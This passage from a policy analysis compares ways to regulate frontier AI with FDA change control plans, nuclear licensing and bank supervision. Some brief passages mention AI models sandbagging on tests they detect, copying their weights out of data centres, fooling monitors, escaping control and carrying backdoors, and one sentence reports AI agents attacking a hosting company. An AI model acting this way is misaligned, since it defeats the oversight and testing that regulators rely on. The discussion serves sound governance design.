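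Most devices reach the market through *clearance*, for which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an older one. Section 515C requires the company to compare its device with the version of the older one that the FDA reviewed, not a version that its maker later changed under a plan. Otherwise, a series of unreviewed changes to one product could gradually shift the standard for the next.

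The FDA published its guidance on change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and replaced it on August 18, 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the newer version, which the agency lists as current in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The guidance isn't binding, so a company can propose another approach that satisfies the statute. The agency may issue more AI guidance, which is among its priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

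### What goes into a plan

A plan begins with a *description of modifications*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks the company to list a limited number of specific changes that it can test. A company might plan to retrain its model on data from more patients, accept images from another brand of scanner, or tune the software for a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The company also states how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will get the same update. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, but suggests that the company limit how much those updates can change.

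The *modification protocol* explains how the company will make and check each change. It covers four matters:

- how the company collects data and keeps test data separate from training data, with test data generally coming from different hospitals
- how it retrains the model
- how it measures performance, with pass marks that it sets in advance
- how it releases the update, informs users and, where appropriate, monitors the results

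The company produces the same evidence that it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but keeps it in its own records.

The *impact assessment* describes the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks. For example, retraining the software on data from one large hospital might improve its average result but make it worse for patients elsewhere. The protocol would then need a test on patients from other hospitals.

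A plan can't cover a new intended use. If the FDA authorized software to look for one lung disease, the maker couldn't use a plan to make it look for tumors. The agency also thinks it could rarely judge in advance a change to a device's *indications for use*, which specify the condition and patients it is for.

If an update fails its tests, the company can keep selling the existing version, because it doesn't have to make a planned change. Releasing the failed update anyway will probably require a new application, and so, generally, will relaxing the pass marks, since that changes the plan. A company that departs from its plan without permission is generally selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, which the FDA can seize or ask a court to block.

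But the company decides whether an update has passed. When it next applies to the FDA for something else, it summarizes the changes it has made under the plan, and the FDA doesn't intend to review again whether they were adequate. The arrangement depends on the company keeping honest records and on the possibility that inspectors will check them.

### One device, from plan to update

Fibresolve, a program from the California company Imvaria, analyzes lung CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In June 2022, Imvaria applied to market the program, and the FDA agreed on January 12, 2024, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN220040*. On June 30, 2025, Imvaria applied to add a change plan, which the FDA cleared on November 7.

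The FDA's clearance documents (2025) list three permitted changes. Imvaria may alter the model's architecture, train it on new data, and add inputs such as age, sex and lung function, as long as the program still uses the CT scan. Each new version must perform at least about as well as the one before, under the same statistical standards as the original device. For all three changes, the public summary gives the main risk as the model losing accuracy or the ability to work on varied patients, and gives testing as the remedy.

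Imvaria then built a second version that combines the original model with a new one that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the program uses only the original model. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, compared the two versions on scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The paper, whose co-authors include Imvaria's chief executive, dates the plan to the original authorization, but FDA records show that the plan came almost two years later.

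The new version had to detect the disease in more than 30% of the patients who had it and correctly clear more than 80% of those who didn't, both by a statistically significant margin. The results also had to statistically rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more from the old version on either measure.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
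| Patients without the disease whom it correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The update passed even though its improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, because the plan only required Imvaria to rule out a serious loss. A 10-point margin is wide for a program that finds 41% of cases, so an update that found slightly fewer patients might also have passed. If Imvaria compared each update only with the latest version, several small losses could add up, although the 30% and 80% minimums would limit the total. Reusing the same patients saves money, but if the company kept choosing updates that did well on them, the results would predict performance on new patients less accurately.

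### Few devices have plans

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a research letter by Patryk Dabek of Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues. Of the 794 AI devices they found that the FDA had authorized from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Of these plans, 90% listed the changes, 83% reported a protocol, 74% explained how the maker would notify users, and 72% included an impact assessment. The researchers worked from FDA databases, so some of the missing parts may exist in confidential documents. Even so, doctors who rely on the public record often can't tell how a device may change.

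*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, a study of 168 AI devices from 2024, found plans for 28 of them, or 16.7%. Some of the difference may come from the years covered and from how the researchers chose devices. Either way, most makers do without a plan. Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. Some makers may not expect to make changes large enough to need a plan.

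The FDA recently refused to exempt certain image-analysis software from review and reaffirmed predetermined change control plans as its preferred way to handle later changes, according to the preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*. Other countries may also adopt these plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalized a document on how agencies can do so.

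### A hypothetical plan for a frontier model

Suppose a regulator has approved a general-purpose model that customers can use only through the developer's servers. The regulator approved it because tests showed that the model gave novices little help with biological weapons, couldn't break into well-defended networks by itself, and blocked nearly all attempts at misuse. The developer now wants advance approval for updates.

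In the description of modifications, the developer asks to repair safeguards, adjust which requests the model refuses on listed topics, and train the model further. All further training since the last full review may total no more than 2% of the computation used to train the original model. The plan excludes publishing the weights and giving the model new powers to act outside the conversation.

Under the protocol, the developer repeats the approval tests before each update, using questions that an outside evaluator keeps secret and regularly replaces. Suppose one pass mark is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 misuse attempts succeed. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes, and the result would hold only for attacks like the ones it tried. If the update passes, 1% of users get it for two days while the developer keeps the old version ready.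 The regulator receives the results before everyone else gets the update, which is a stricter requirement than having the company keep the results in its own files.

The impact assessment describes the problems each change could cause. A repair that stops one jailbreak might make another easier, and training on medical papers might teach the model something useful for making weapons. The assessment pairs each danger with a test that could detect it.

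The plan would also need to limit retries. Under Fibresolve's statistical test, an update just bad enough that it should fail has a 5% chance of passing. If an AI developer tested 14 such updates and the results were independent, it would have about an even chance of getting at least one through. Few device makers update often enough for this to matter, but an AI developer could train 14 variants quickly. The regulator could require a stricter result after each failure.

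Here is how such a plan might treat five common changes:

| Change | Could officials approve it in advance? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety patch | Yes | The repair leaves the model's abilities alone, and tests show that the other safeguards still work. An urgent patch might go out first if the developer tests it within days. |
| New refusal policy | Yes, if it is stricter or loosens refusals only on listed harmless topics | Answering questions about weapons that the approved model refused would need a new decision. |
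| Further training | Yes, in small amounts | Total computation stays under the cap and dangerous abilities stay within limits. |
| New tools | Mostly no | A calculator adds little risk, but control of a computer or a bank account lets the model do things that officials never tested. |
| Successor model | No | Tests of the old model are weak evidence about the new one, though the developer could reuse the methods. |

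The patch would be easier to approve in advance than the other changes, and officials would least want to delay it. The Responsible Advanced AI Act would impose a wait for a new permit, which a change plan could remove for repairs officials had foreseen.

### When an updated model becomes a new one

The table treats further training and a successor model differently, but developers and officials may disagree about which category a change belongs in. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a reassessment before "large" updates but didn't define "large". Version numbers don't help, because developers choose them partly for marketing.

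The question would come up often. OpenAI released three models within 126 days in 2025: GPT-5 on August 7, GPT-5.1 on November 12 and GPT-5.2 on December 11. The FDA took 130 days to review the plan for Fibresolve, a program that answers one yes-or-no question. If a regulator took that long and treated every release as a new product, a review of GPT-5.1 that began on its release date would have ended more than three months after GPT-5.2 replaced it.

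Counting the computation used for further training would be simple, and officials could check the number against the developer's records. But a model can become more dangerous without further training if its developer gives it better tools, and a small amount of training can remove its safeguards. A rule based on test scores would catch some of these changes but miss dangers that nobody had written a test for.

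When a manufacturer updates a device, FDA officials ask whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or whether it alters the intended use, rather than whether the device is now a different one. An AI regulator could similarly treat an updated model as new when the evidence for the last approval no longer supports releasing it. Any of several signs could trigger a full review, such as computation above the cap, a jump in a dangerous ability, a new kind of tool or a different architecture.

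Officials should measure each of these from the last version they reviewed. If they compared each update only with the one before, a developer could add 20% more training in ten 2% steps without ever triggering a review. Section 515C uses the same baseline when a company compares its device with an older one.

### Why a general-purpose model fits badly

A device plan depends on a narrow intended use. Imvaria can improve Fibresolve's accuracy, but the program will still look for only one disease. People use a frontier model to write code, discuss an illness, plan a business and much else. If the model's intended use is "general assistance", nearly every change stays within that use, including dangerous ones. If the regulator instead lists permitted uses, the list will be out of date immediately.

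The FDA has faced a version of this problem with medical devices that use generative AI, the subject of a discussion paper it published in August 2026. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency named uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use as one of the risks. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that such devices can accept open-ended inputs and give different answers to similar prompts, so one test run may reveal little. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the paper contains 26 questions and isn't even draft guidance. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the FDA has little experience to pass on to an AI regulator.

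Frontier developers also often can't predict what further training will add to a model. The FDA wants specific changes that a company can test, and it excludes most new indications because officials can't judge them beforehand. Fibresolve's tests are meant to catch a loss of accuracy, since a more accurate version is better for patients. But improving a frontier model can make it more dangerous. Training it to find bugs more reliably may also make it better at attacking computers, so the plan would need upper limits on some abilities as well as minimum standards for the safeguards.

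Customers may also modify a frontier model themselves, by training a version on their own data or connecting it to their own tools. Fibresolve, by contrast, runs on servers that Imvaria controls, and a hospital receives only the report. The FDA allows device plans to include local changes, such as different updates for different hospitals, if the maker explains when and why they will happen. A frontier developer could likewise offer training only through its own service and automatically test each customer's version. It would not have this control over a model whose weights it had published.

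A company that builds a medical product on another developer's model also depends on that developer, which may change the model while the product is in use. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists this among the changes the agency wants to address. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the device maker would have to evaluate the finished device rather than the underlying model, and the FDA asks how makers can detect and respond to a supplier's updates. A supplier might give the FDA a confidential file about its model, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that this wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use. A frontier plan could help by requiring developers to give notice of updates and keep old versions available while customers run their own tests.

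### Limits on risk in place of limits on use

The best reply to these problems is to define the plan by risk. Officials would approve in advance any update that kept the model below set limits for a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and kept its safeguards above set minimums. They wouldn't need to know what people used the model for, and new uses wouldn't affect the approval. If an update crossed a limit, the developer would have to hold it back and apply for a full review, whatever the update was meant to do.

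This solves much of the problem of intended use and part of the problem of prediction. Nobody has to predict exactly what further training will do if the developer measures the result before release. It also gives officials a reason to allow more training when a model is far below the limits and less when it is close to them.

Its main weakness is that a test shows only what the testers got a model to do. A low score on a hacking test may mean that the model can't hack, that the testers used poor tools, or that the model detected the test and performed below its ability. Fibresolve's testers could check its answers against tissue samples for almost 95% of the patients. Nothing equally reliable shows what a determined attacker could do with a frontier model. Regulators can leave a wide margin below each limit, but they would have to guess how wide to make it.

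A plan based on risk limits also can't cover a danger that nobody has listed. That is a good reason to keep the cap on computation even when all the scores look safe, and to make the plan expire after a few months so that officials can add tests for newly discovered dangers. Covington notes that the FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for robust monitoring afterward. An AI regulator could do the same for a model on the developer's servers, because the developer can restore the previous version within hours, but this would be a poor approach to harms that happen faster than that.

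Advance approval would save the most time for models well below the limits. As a developer's models approached a limit, more of its updates would need a full review, and the most capable models would probably reach that point first. Officials could raise the limit so that fewer updates needed full review, but they would then need evidence that society could cope with the greater risk, and testing the model alone cannot provide that evidence.

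## Approval before training, on the nuclear model

A change plan takes effect only after officials have approved a finished model. Some proposals require the first approval much earlier, before a developer begins a large training run. They often draw on the licensing of nuclear plants, whose owners have traditionally needed one permission to build and another to operate. The general reason for starting so early, given by Anderljung and colleagues, is that someone can steal a model, or its developer can use it, before any release.

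### Belfield's four phases

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes four institutions for governing frontier AI, most of which have nuclear precedents. The first is domestic regulation of training runs above a compute threshold, initially 10^26 operations. It would grow out of four reporting duties that governments were introducing in 2024, and each duty would become stricter as models became more dangerous. In the United States, those duties came from President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the federal government would have to start again.

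In the first phase, a developer tells the government that it is planning a large training run. Later it must also submit a risk assessment, for example a safety case arguing that the run is acceptably safe. This would cover the abilities the developer expects, the dangers they bring, the security of the weights, and the tests it plans. Outside assessors could comment on the document or do the assessment themselves. In time, a regulator might have to approve each run, and would do so only if satisfied that the risks were low. Belfield's precedents for this step are rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments. These are in some ways closer to a training run than a reactor is, because each is a single event with a beginning and an end.

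The second phase concerns theft. Developers would first describe their security to the government and later have to meet fixed standards, perhaps based on five levels defined by the research organization RAND. When Belfield wrote, no company met the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Keeping out a hostile state might require help from the developer's own government.

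The third phase is meant to catch undeclared runs. Companies would report large data centers and large computing jobs for foreign customers, and auditors would later receive anonymized records of how the chips are used. Auditors might also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with a secret run, though the auditor wouldn't see what it was computing. Officials could halt an undeclared run and penalize those responsible.

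The fourth phase adds a second approval, before release. Independent bodies would test the model, and the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before approving it. Belfield gives little detail on what happens after release.

To enforce these rules, governments could let only participating companies accumulate the latest chips. A company that refused oversight would then have trouble starting a frontier training run, so officials wouldn't have to rely on punishing it later.

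### A charter to build advanced AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter scheme in September 2026. Their bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that AI companies would have to give the department complete access to their data centers and other infrastructure, and that the department could change the threshold.

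GPT-4 probably exceeded that threshold, so the pause would cover new systems on the scale of a model from early 2023. The pause would also have no fixed end, so it would continue if Congress never gave the department enough money to hire its staff.

The charter covers a company, as a bank's does, while Belfield's approval covers a single training run. A chartered company might be able to start a run ten times larger without asking again, unless the department's rules for reviewing models prevented it. No charter could authorize superintelligence, which the bill would ban permanently. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. A developer would have to predict whether its next model would meet that definition, because training the model to find out might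 itself break the law.

### What a construction permit leaves open

TerraPower is building a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The company has to convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the plant will be safe, but it doesn't have to prove everything at once. The NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025) explains that a construction permit doesn't approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant asks for that, and TerraPower's subsidiary didn't ask. The agency's independent advisers supported the permit but listed matters that need special attention before the plant can operate, including sodium fires, earthquakes and proof that the passive cooling works. The company risks building the plant and then failing to get an operating license.

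The NRC can safely postpone these questions because a half-built reactor without fuel can't melt down. A model may already be dangerous partway through training, so an AI regulator would have to settle security and containment before training began, though it could leave the safeguards for public use until the release decision. Mark and Scher compare security and containment measures to the accident-prevention features that the NRC requires in reactors. Their examples are *air-gapping* (keeping the computers disconnected from outside networks) and protection against the weights getting out. They also advise regulators to define what right a developer has to develop a model and when that right begins. A training permit should state plainly that it gives no right to release the model, because a company that has spent billions of dollars on training will press hard for permission to sell the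 result.

The safety case also has nuclear origins. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965, and the developer is supposed to keep it updated from the start of development until the system is retired. For a frontier model, the first version would argue only that training is safe. Later versions would add test results and cover release.

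### Changes that a plant can make without asking

American reactor operators can make many changes on their own authority under 10 CFR 50.59. Unlike the maker of a medical device, an operator doesn't have to list the changes in advance. It checks each one against eight criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*. It needs a license amendment if a change meets any of them or would alter the technical specifications in its license. The table groups the eight criteria and lists what a similar rule might cover for AI.

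| A reactor operator must ask if the change would... | An AI developer might have to ask if the change would... |
|---|---|
| More than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction that the safety report analyzed | More than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of a misuse or failure that the safety case analyzed |
| Make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result | Make possible a type of harm that the safety case didn't consider |
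| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | Exceed or alter a limit that protects the weights or keeps the model contained |
| Depart from the method of analysis behind the safety report | Replace the tests, or the way of scoring them |

When a nuclear plant operator makes a change that doesn't need the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission, it records why permission wasn't needed and sends the commission a summary of such changes at least every 24 months. For AI, the interval would have to be far shorter.

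The last row is worth copying because it stops a company from passing a test by choosing an easier one. The second row would cause trouble because a developer that gives a model another month of training can't rule out a new kind of harm, whereas engineers can work out whether a new valve creates a new way for a plant to fail. Nearly all further training would need permission if officials read the criterion strictly, and almost none would if they read it loosely.

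The rule also treats earlier changes as part of the safety report, so the operator compares each new change with the current plant. The limits on the barriers would still hold, but for AI the last version that officials reviewed would be a safer baseline, as with device updates.

### Predicting what an untrained model will do

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites an NRC standard that a reactor design must be expected to have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. A hundred reactors exactly at that limit would average one meltdown per century. Engineers estimate such frequencies by combining the failure rates of parts. For example, suppose a pipe breaks once in 100 years, the first backup cooling system fails once in 1,000 attempts, and the second fails once in 100. If the failures are independent, all three happen together about once in 10 million years.

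A developer could draw up the same sequence for a model that tries to copy its weights out of a data center, but the developer would have no reliable figure for how likely the model is to try. The later failures also wouldn't be independent, because a model that can fool one monitor can probably fool a similar one.

Although the Kemmerer reactor has an unusual design, the NRC reached firm conclusions about it from physics. For example, its sodium coolant is at low pressure, so it wouldn't drive radioactive material out of the reactor. But nobody can deduce from an AI model's architecture and training data whether it will be able to design a virus.

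*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* accepts that a watertight safety case for a very advanced model may be impossible before training, but it recommends that a project stop at each of several preset thresholds until its technical teams can make the case for continuing. If officials demanded a complete case before training, they would in effect ban such models. A case covering only the period up to the next threshold would be easier to make, because the developer could study the partly trained model and would not have to forecast as far ahead. *Certified Safe* would add a margin for error by requiring safeguards strong enough for a somewhat more capable model than the developer expects. This seems the most workable form of training approval, although a dangerous skill could still appear between checks.

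### Few companies and very large data centers

Belfield's best argument for the nuclear comparison is that frontier training is hard to hide. Perhaps five to ten companies each do one or two frontier training runs a year, so a regulator might receive 5 to 20 applications annually. Many steps in the advanced chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest run could need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people.

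Officials could hardly overlook such a site, but they couldn't tell from the outside whether its chips were training a new model or serving customers. To find out, they would need the usage reports from the third phase or on-site staff like the NRC's resident inspectors.

Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if developers found far more efficient algorithms or could spread one training run over many sites. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer when it answers. A permit based on the size of the initial training run would not cover that improvement. Chip controls would still have some effect, because long reasoning for millions of users also takes a lot of hardware.

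### The time and cost of a reactor review

TerraPower began talking to the NRC about Kemmerer in 2022, according to C3 News Magazine, and filed its application in March 2024. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* says the application was 14,000 pages long. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant* reports that the NRC planned to take 27 months after accepting the application, but its staff finished the technical review in 18. The commissioners then had to vote, and the NRC issued the permit on March 9, 2026, a little over 23 months after TerraPower applied. Nobody had requested a hearing to contest the application, which would probably have made the process longer.

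The environmental review came in 25% under budget, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026), and the safety review came in 11% under, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor*. The NRC charges for its reviews by the staff hour, so a slow review raises the applicant's fees as well as delaying the project. TerraPower expects to finish construction in February 2031, but it can't start the reactor without the operating license.

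This was fast by the agency's recent standards. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* says only two reactors began operating in nearly 40 years under the earlier process, though high construction costs probably also discouraged builders. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC to lower its fees and strengthen its capacity to review new technologies. An executive order in May 2025 led to deadlines of 12 to 18 months for licensing decisions. In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, its first new framework for licensing reactors since 1989 (NRC 2026). The older rules assumed water-cooled reactors, so companies with other designs had to request exemptions, and Kemmerer received four. Regulators say Part 53 could cut design reviews to 18 months or less and application costs by at least half, according to Construction Owners' *NRC Finalizes Part 53 Rule,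 Opening Door for Faster, Cheaper Nuclear Construction*.

Kemmerer's review ended before Part 53 took effect, so the time saved came largely from better management, including a small core team and more direct auditing of the company's work. Experience can also reduce the work. Power Magazine reports that the NRC's review of Hermes 2, a pair of test reactors, took 60% fewer staff resources than its review of the first Hermes reactor. An AI regulator might similarly save effort on a developer's second application, at least where the new model resembled the old one.

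Even the improved pace is far too slow for AI. Kemmerer's 23 months are about 5% of the plant's planned 40-year life. For a model that its developer replaces after one year, the same share would be two and a half weeks. A regulator could meet such a deadline only if it had already examined the developer's security and forecasting methods and had staff who knew the company well.

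## Continuous supervision of developers, on the banking model

When a bank launches a product, its examiners usually know the bank well from years of reading its records. Wills wants officials to know frontier AI developers equally well. Developers would send them regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors would ask for more wherever something worried them. At first, supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could order changes to a model, delay its release or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's license.

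### When supervision is worth its risks

Wills doesn't recommend supervision for every industry, because it gives officials a lot of power and sometimes little accountability. His full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three conditions for using it: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters enough to justify the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it.

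Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three. Detailed rules would soon be out of date, and lawsuits work poorly for harms that affect a whole society, such as the use of a model to develop weapons. Supervisors could also learn of a model's new ability before anyone else outside the developer, and could give hospitals or power companies time to prepare before the model's public release.

The first condition is hard to establish. New York's transparency law has not taken effect and California's is new, so nobody can yet show that lighter rules have failed. The second depends on how likely the worst harms are, and Wills calls many of them speculative. The third depends on whether officials could spot a problem at an AI company and get the company to fix it. Bank supervisors don't always manage to do both.

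In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This approach suits supervision because a company's managers and security practices usually outlast any one of its models.

Wills admits that supervision risks arbitrary decisions, deference to industry and theft of secrets. Supervisors could also be so zealous that they hold back useful products, or their job could keep expanding until they neglect the gravest dangers. The Senate framework of 2023, which covered facial recognition as well as GPT-4, shows how easily that expansion could happen.

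Bank regulators already use the defenses against regulatory capture that Anderljung and colleagues suggested for AI, such as rotating staff and requiring waiting periods before officials take industry jobs. They also run *horizontal examinations*, in which one team examines the same topic at many banks. But there are perhaps five frontier developers, so an official rotated off one team will often join a team supervising a direct rival, and may know the first company's secrets. The developers are also the most obvious future employers for anyone with the right skills.

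### What a license would add

A license under Wills's scheme would be easy to get, because a developer would only have to accept supervision. The license would be useful mainly because the developer couldn't later stop cooperating and continue as before.

Officials would rarely want to revoke a license, but they could restrict what it allows. When the management rating of certain large banking groups falls below satisfactory, US law requires them to get the Federal Reserve's approval before making some acquisitions or starting some new activities, though they can continue to serve existing customers. Similarly, an AI developer that was late in fixing a security problem could continue to serve its current models but need approval to begin a larger training run. Only developers that had given officials a reason to worry would need approval for each run.

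Supervision differs from drug approval mainly when officials are slow. A company that needs approval has to wait, while a supervised developer can release its model unless somebody objects in time, so the public bears the risk of the delay. Requiring developers to give officials a few weeks' notice of each release would reduce this risk but bring back some of the wait.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

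The Federal Reserve's own review, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr, came out seven weeks later. It blamed the bank's management first, but also the supervisors, who had been slow to see how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Still, when the bank failed it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had criticized its preparations for a sudden loss of deposits in 2021, and its board and risk management in 2022. They then lowered its management rating, which triggered the limits on expansion. They also started work on an enforcement action, but the bank failed before they finished it.

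Some staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. Supervisors with wide discretion can use it to delay action. An AI law could make delay harder by setting a deadline for each serious finding and a penalty that applies automatically unless a senior official explains in writing why it shouldn't.

The penalty would also have to fit the problem. Limits on expansion did nothing about the bonds that Silicon Valley Bank already owned. Similarly, banning a developer's next training run would not stop its staff from using a dangerous model they already had, so supervisors would need the power to restrict internal use.

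These supervisors also had much better measurements than an AI supervisor would. Banks follow common accounting rules, and the bank's published accounts showed its losses on its bonds. Regulators can calculate a *capital ratio*, which is the money a bank could lose before its depositors were in danger, divided by its risk-weighted assets. More than 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2015, so examiners know what a bank in trouble looks like. AI developers have no standard accounts of risk and no equivalent of the capital ratio, and no frontier developer has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that supervision is supposed to prevent. Wills counts this uncertainty in favor of discretion, but it also makes discretion harder to use, because a developer can more easily dispute a finding when there is no agreed way to measure the danger.

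### Buffers and warning signs for the whole industry

Before the 2008 crisis, regulators mostly examined banks one at a time and paid too little attention to the risks banks shared. *Macro-prudential* regulation deals with risks to the financial system as a whole. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a version for the models that AI developers use internally, which are often more capable and less regulated than their public ones. The proposal has two layers, one for reporting problems and one for measuring risk.

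In the reporting layer, company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches and hidden flaws such as backdoors. In the United States, the Commerce Department's export control bureau might receive the reports, and the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), might assess them. The reports would go to expert groups on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would agree in advance on its first steps, such as cutting a model off from the network.

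The second layer would give each model three scores:

- *Effective Compute-at-Risk* estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It equals C × A × R, where C is the effective training compute, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach into other systems. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry.
- *Cumulative Red-Team Hours* counts the time that experts have spent attacking the model, and gives more weight to independent testers and to those with deeper access.
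- The *Alignment Robustness Score* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and during long tasks.

Suppose a model has an effective compute of 10^26 operations, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5. Its first score is 4 × 10^25. If the developer connects it to enough internal systems to raise its reach to 1, the score doubles without any further training. For the second score, Mehta suggests a weight of 1.0 for testers who can see the model's internals and 0.2 for those who can only send it questions. A thousand hours of testing by fully independent outsiders who can only send questions would count as 200. These weights are placeholders and would need refining in a pilot.

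A high first score or low scores on the others would require a larger *buffer*. For a bank this means more capital, while for an AI developer it would mean more testing, more independent audits, fewer tools for the model or slower deployment. The most important developers would face stricter requirements across all their models.

Buffers would also grow when the whole industry was advancing quickly. Mehta's *Capability Surge Index* would track how fast the leading developers' combined Compute-at-Risk was rising, along with benchmark trends and the results of dangerous-capability tests. Officials would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide how much to tighten the rules. Some events would trigger action sooner. Controls could tighten at once if a model crossed a preset limit for a dangerous ability. If one type of jailbreak worked on two companies' models, the coordinator would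 treat it as a sign of a shared weakness.

The scoring measures autonomy and reach relative to the current leader, so the autonomy scores would not change if every company's models became twice as autonomous at the same time. The combined Compute-at-Risk would not reflect this increase, and officials would have to rely on the index's other inputs to notice it.

The speed of progress is also hard to measure. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. But other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. A regulator might leave the buffers alone at 1.1 but would probably tighten them sharply at 2.9.

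Mehta expects companies to game the scores, as banks have gamed theirs. Banks can use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are, and international rules now stop the result from falling below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. Mehta wants similar standard tables for autonomy and reach, so that a developer couldn't simply declare its model harmless. Officials could also misuse the system, for example by punishing companies that had lost political favor. Mehta would therefore restrict how officials could use the reports and make the scheme expire unless legislators renewed it.

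Mehta also concedes that the banking comparison has limits. No market continuously prices an AI developer's risk, and no one can act as a central bank in a crisis. The US government guaranteed all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits two days after it failed, but has no comparable way to contain a model that has escaped. The scheme would start as a voluntary pilot because neither of the proposed American agencies can require companies to report AI incidents.

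### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI. These pledges followed an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors.

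In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving METR this access. Six METR staff members have Anthropic equipment, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

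| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can they see? | Any of the bank's records, and its staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| What can they publish? | Almost nothing about a particular bank | Their findings, without a company veto but with redactions | Their findings, with redactions and further limits |
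| What can they require? | Corrections, with orders and fines if the bank refuses | Nothing | Nothing |
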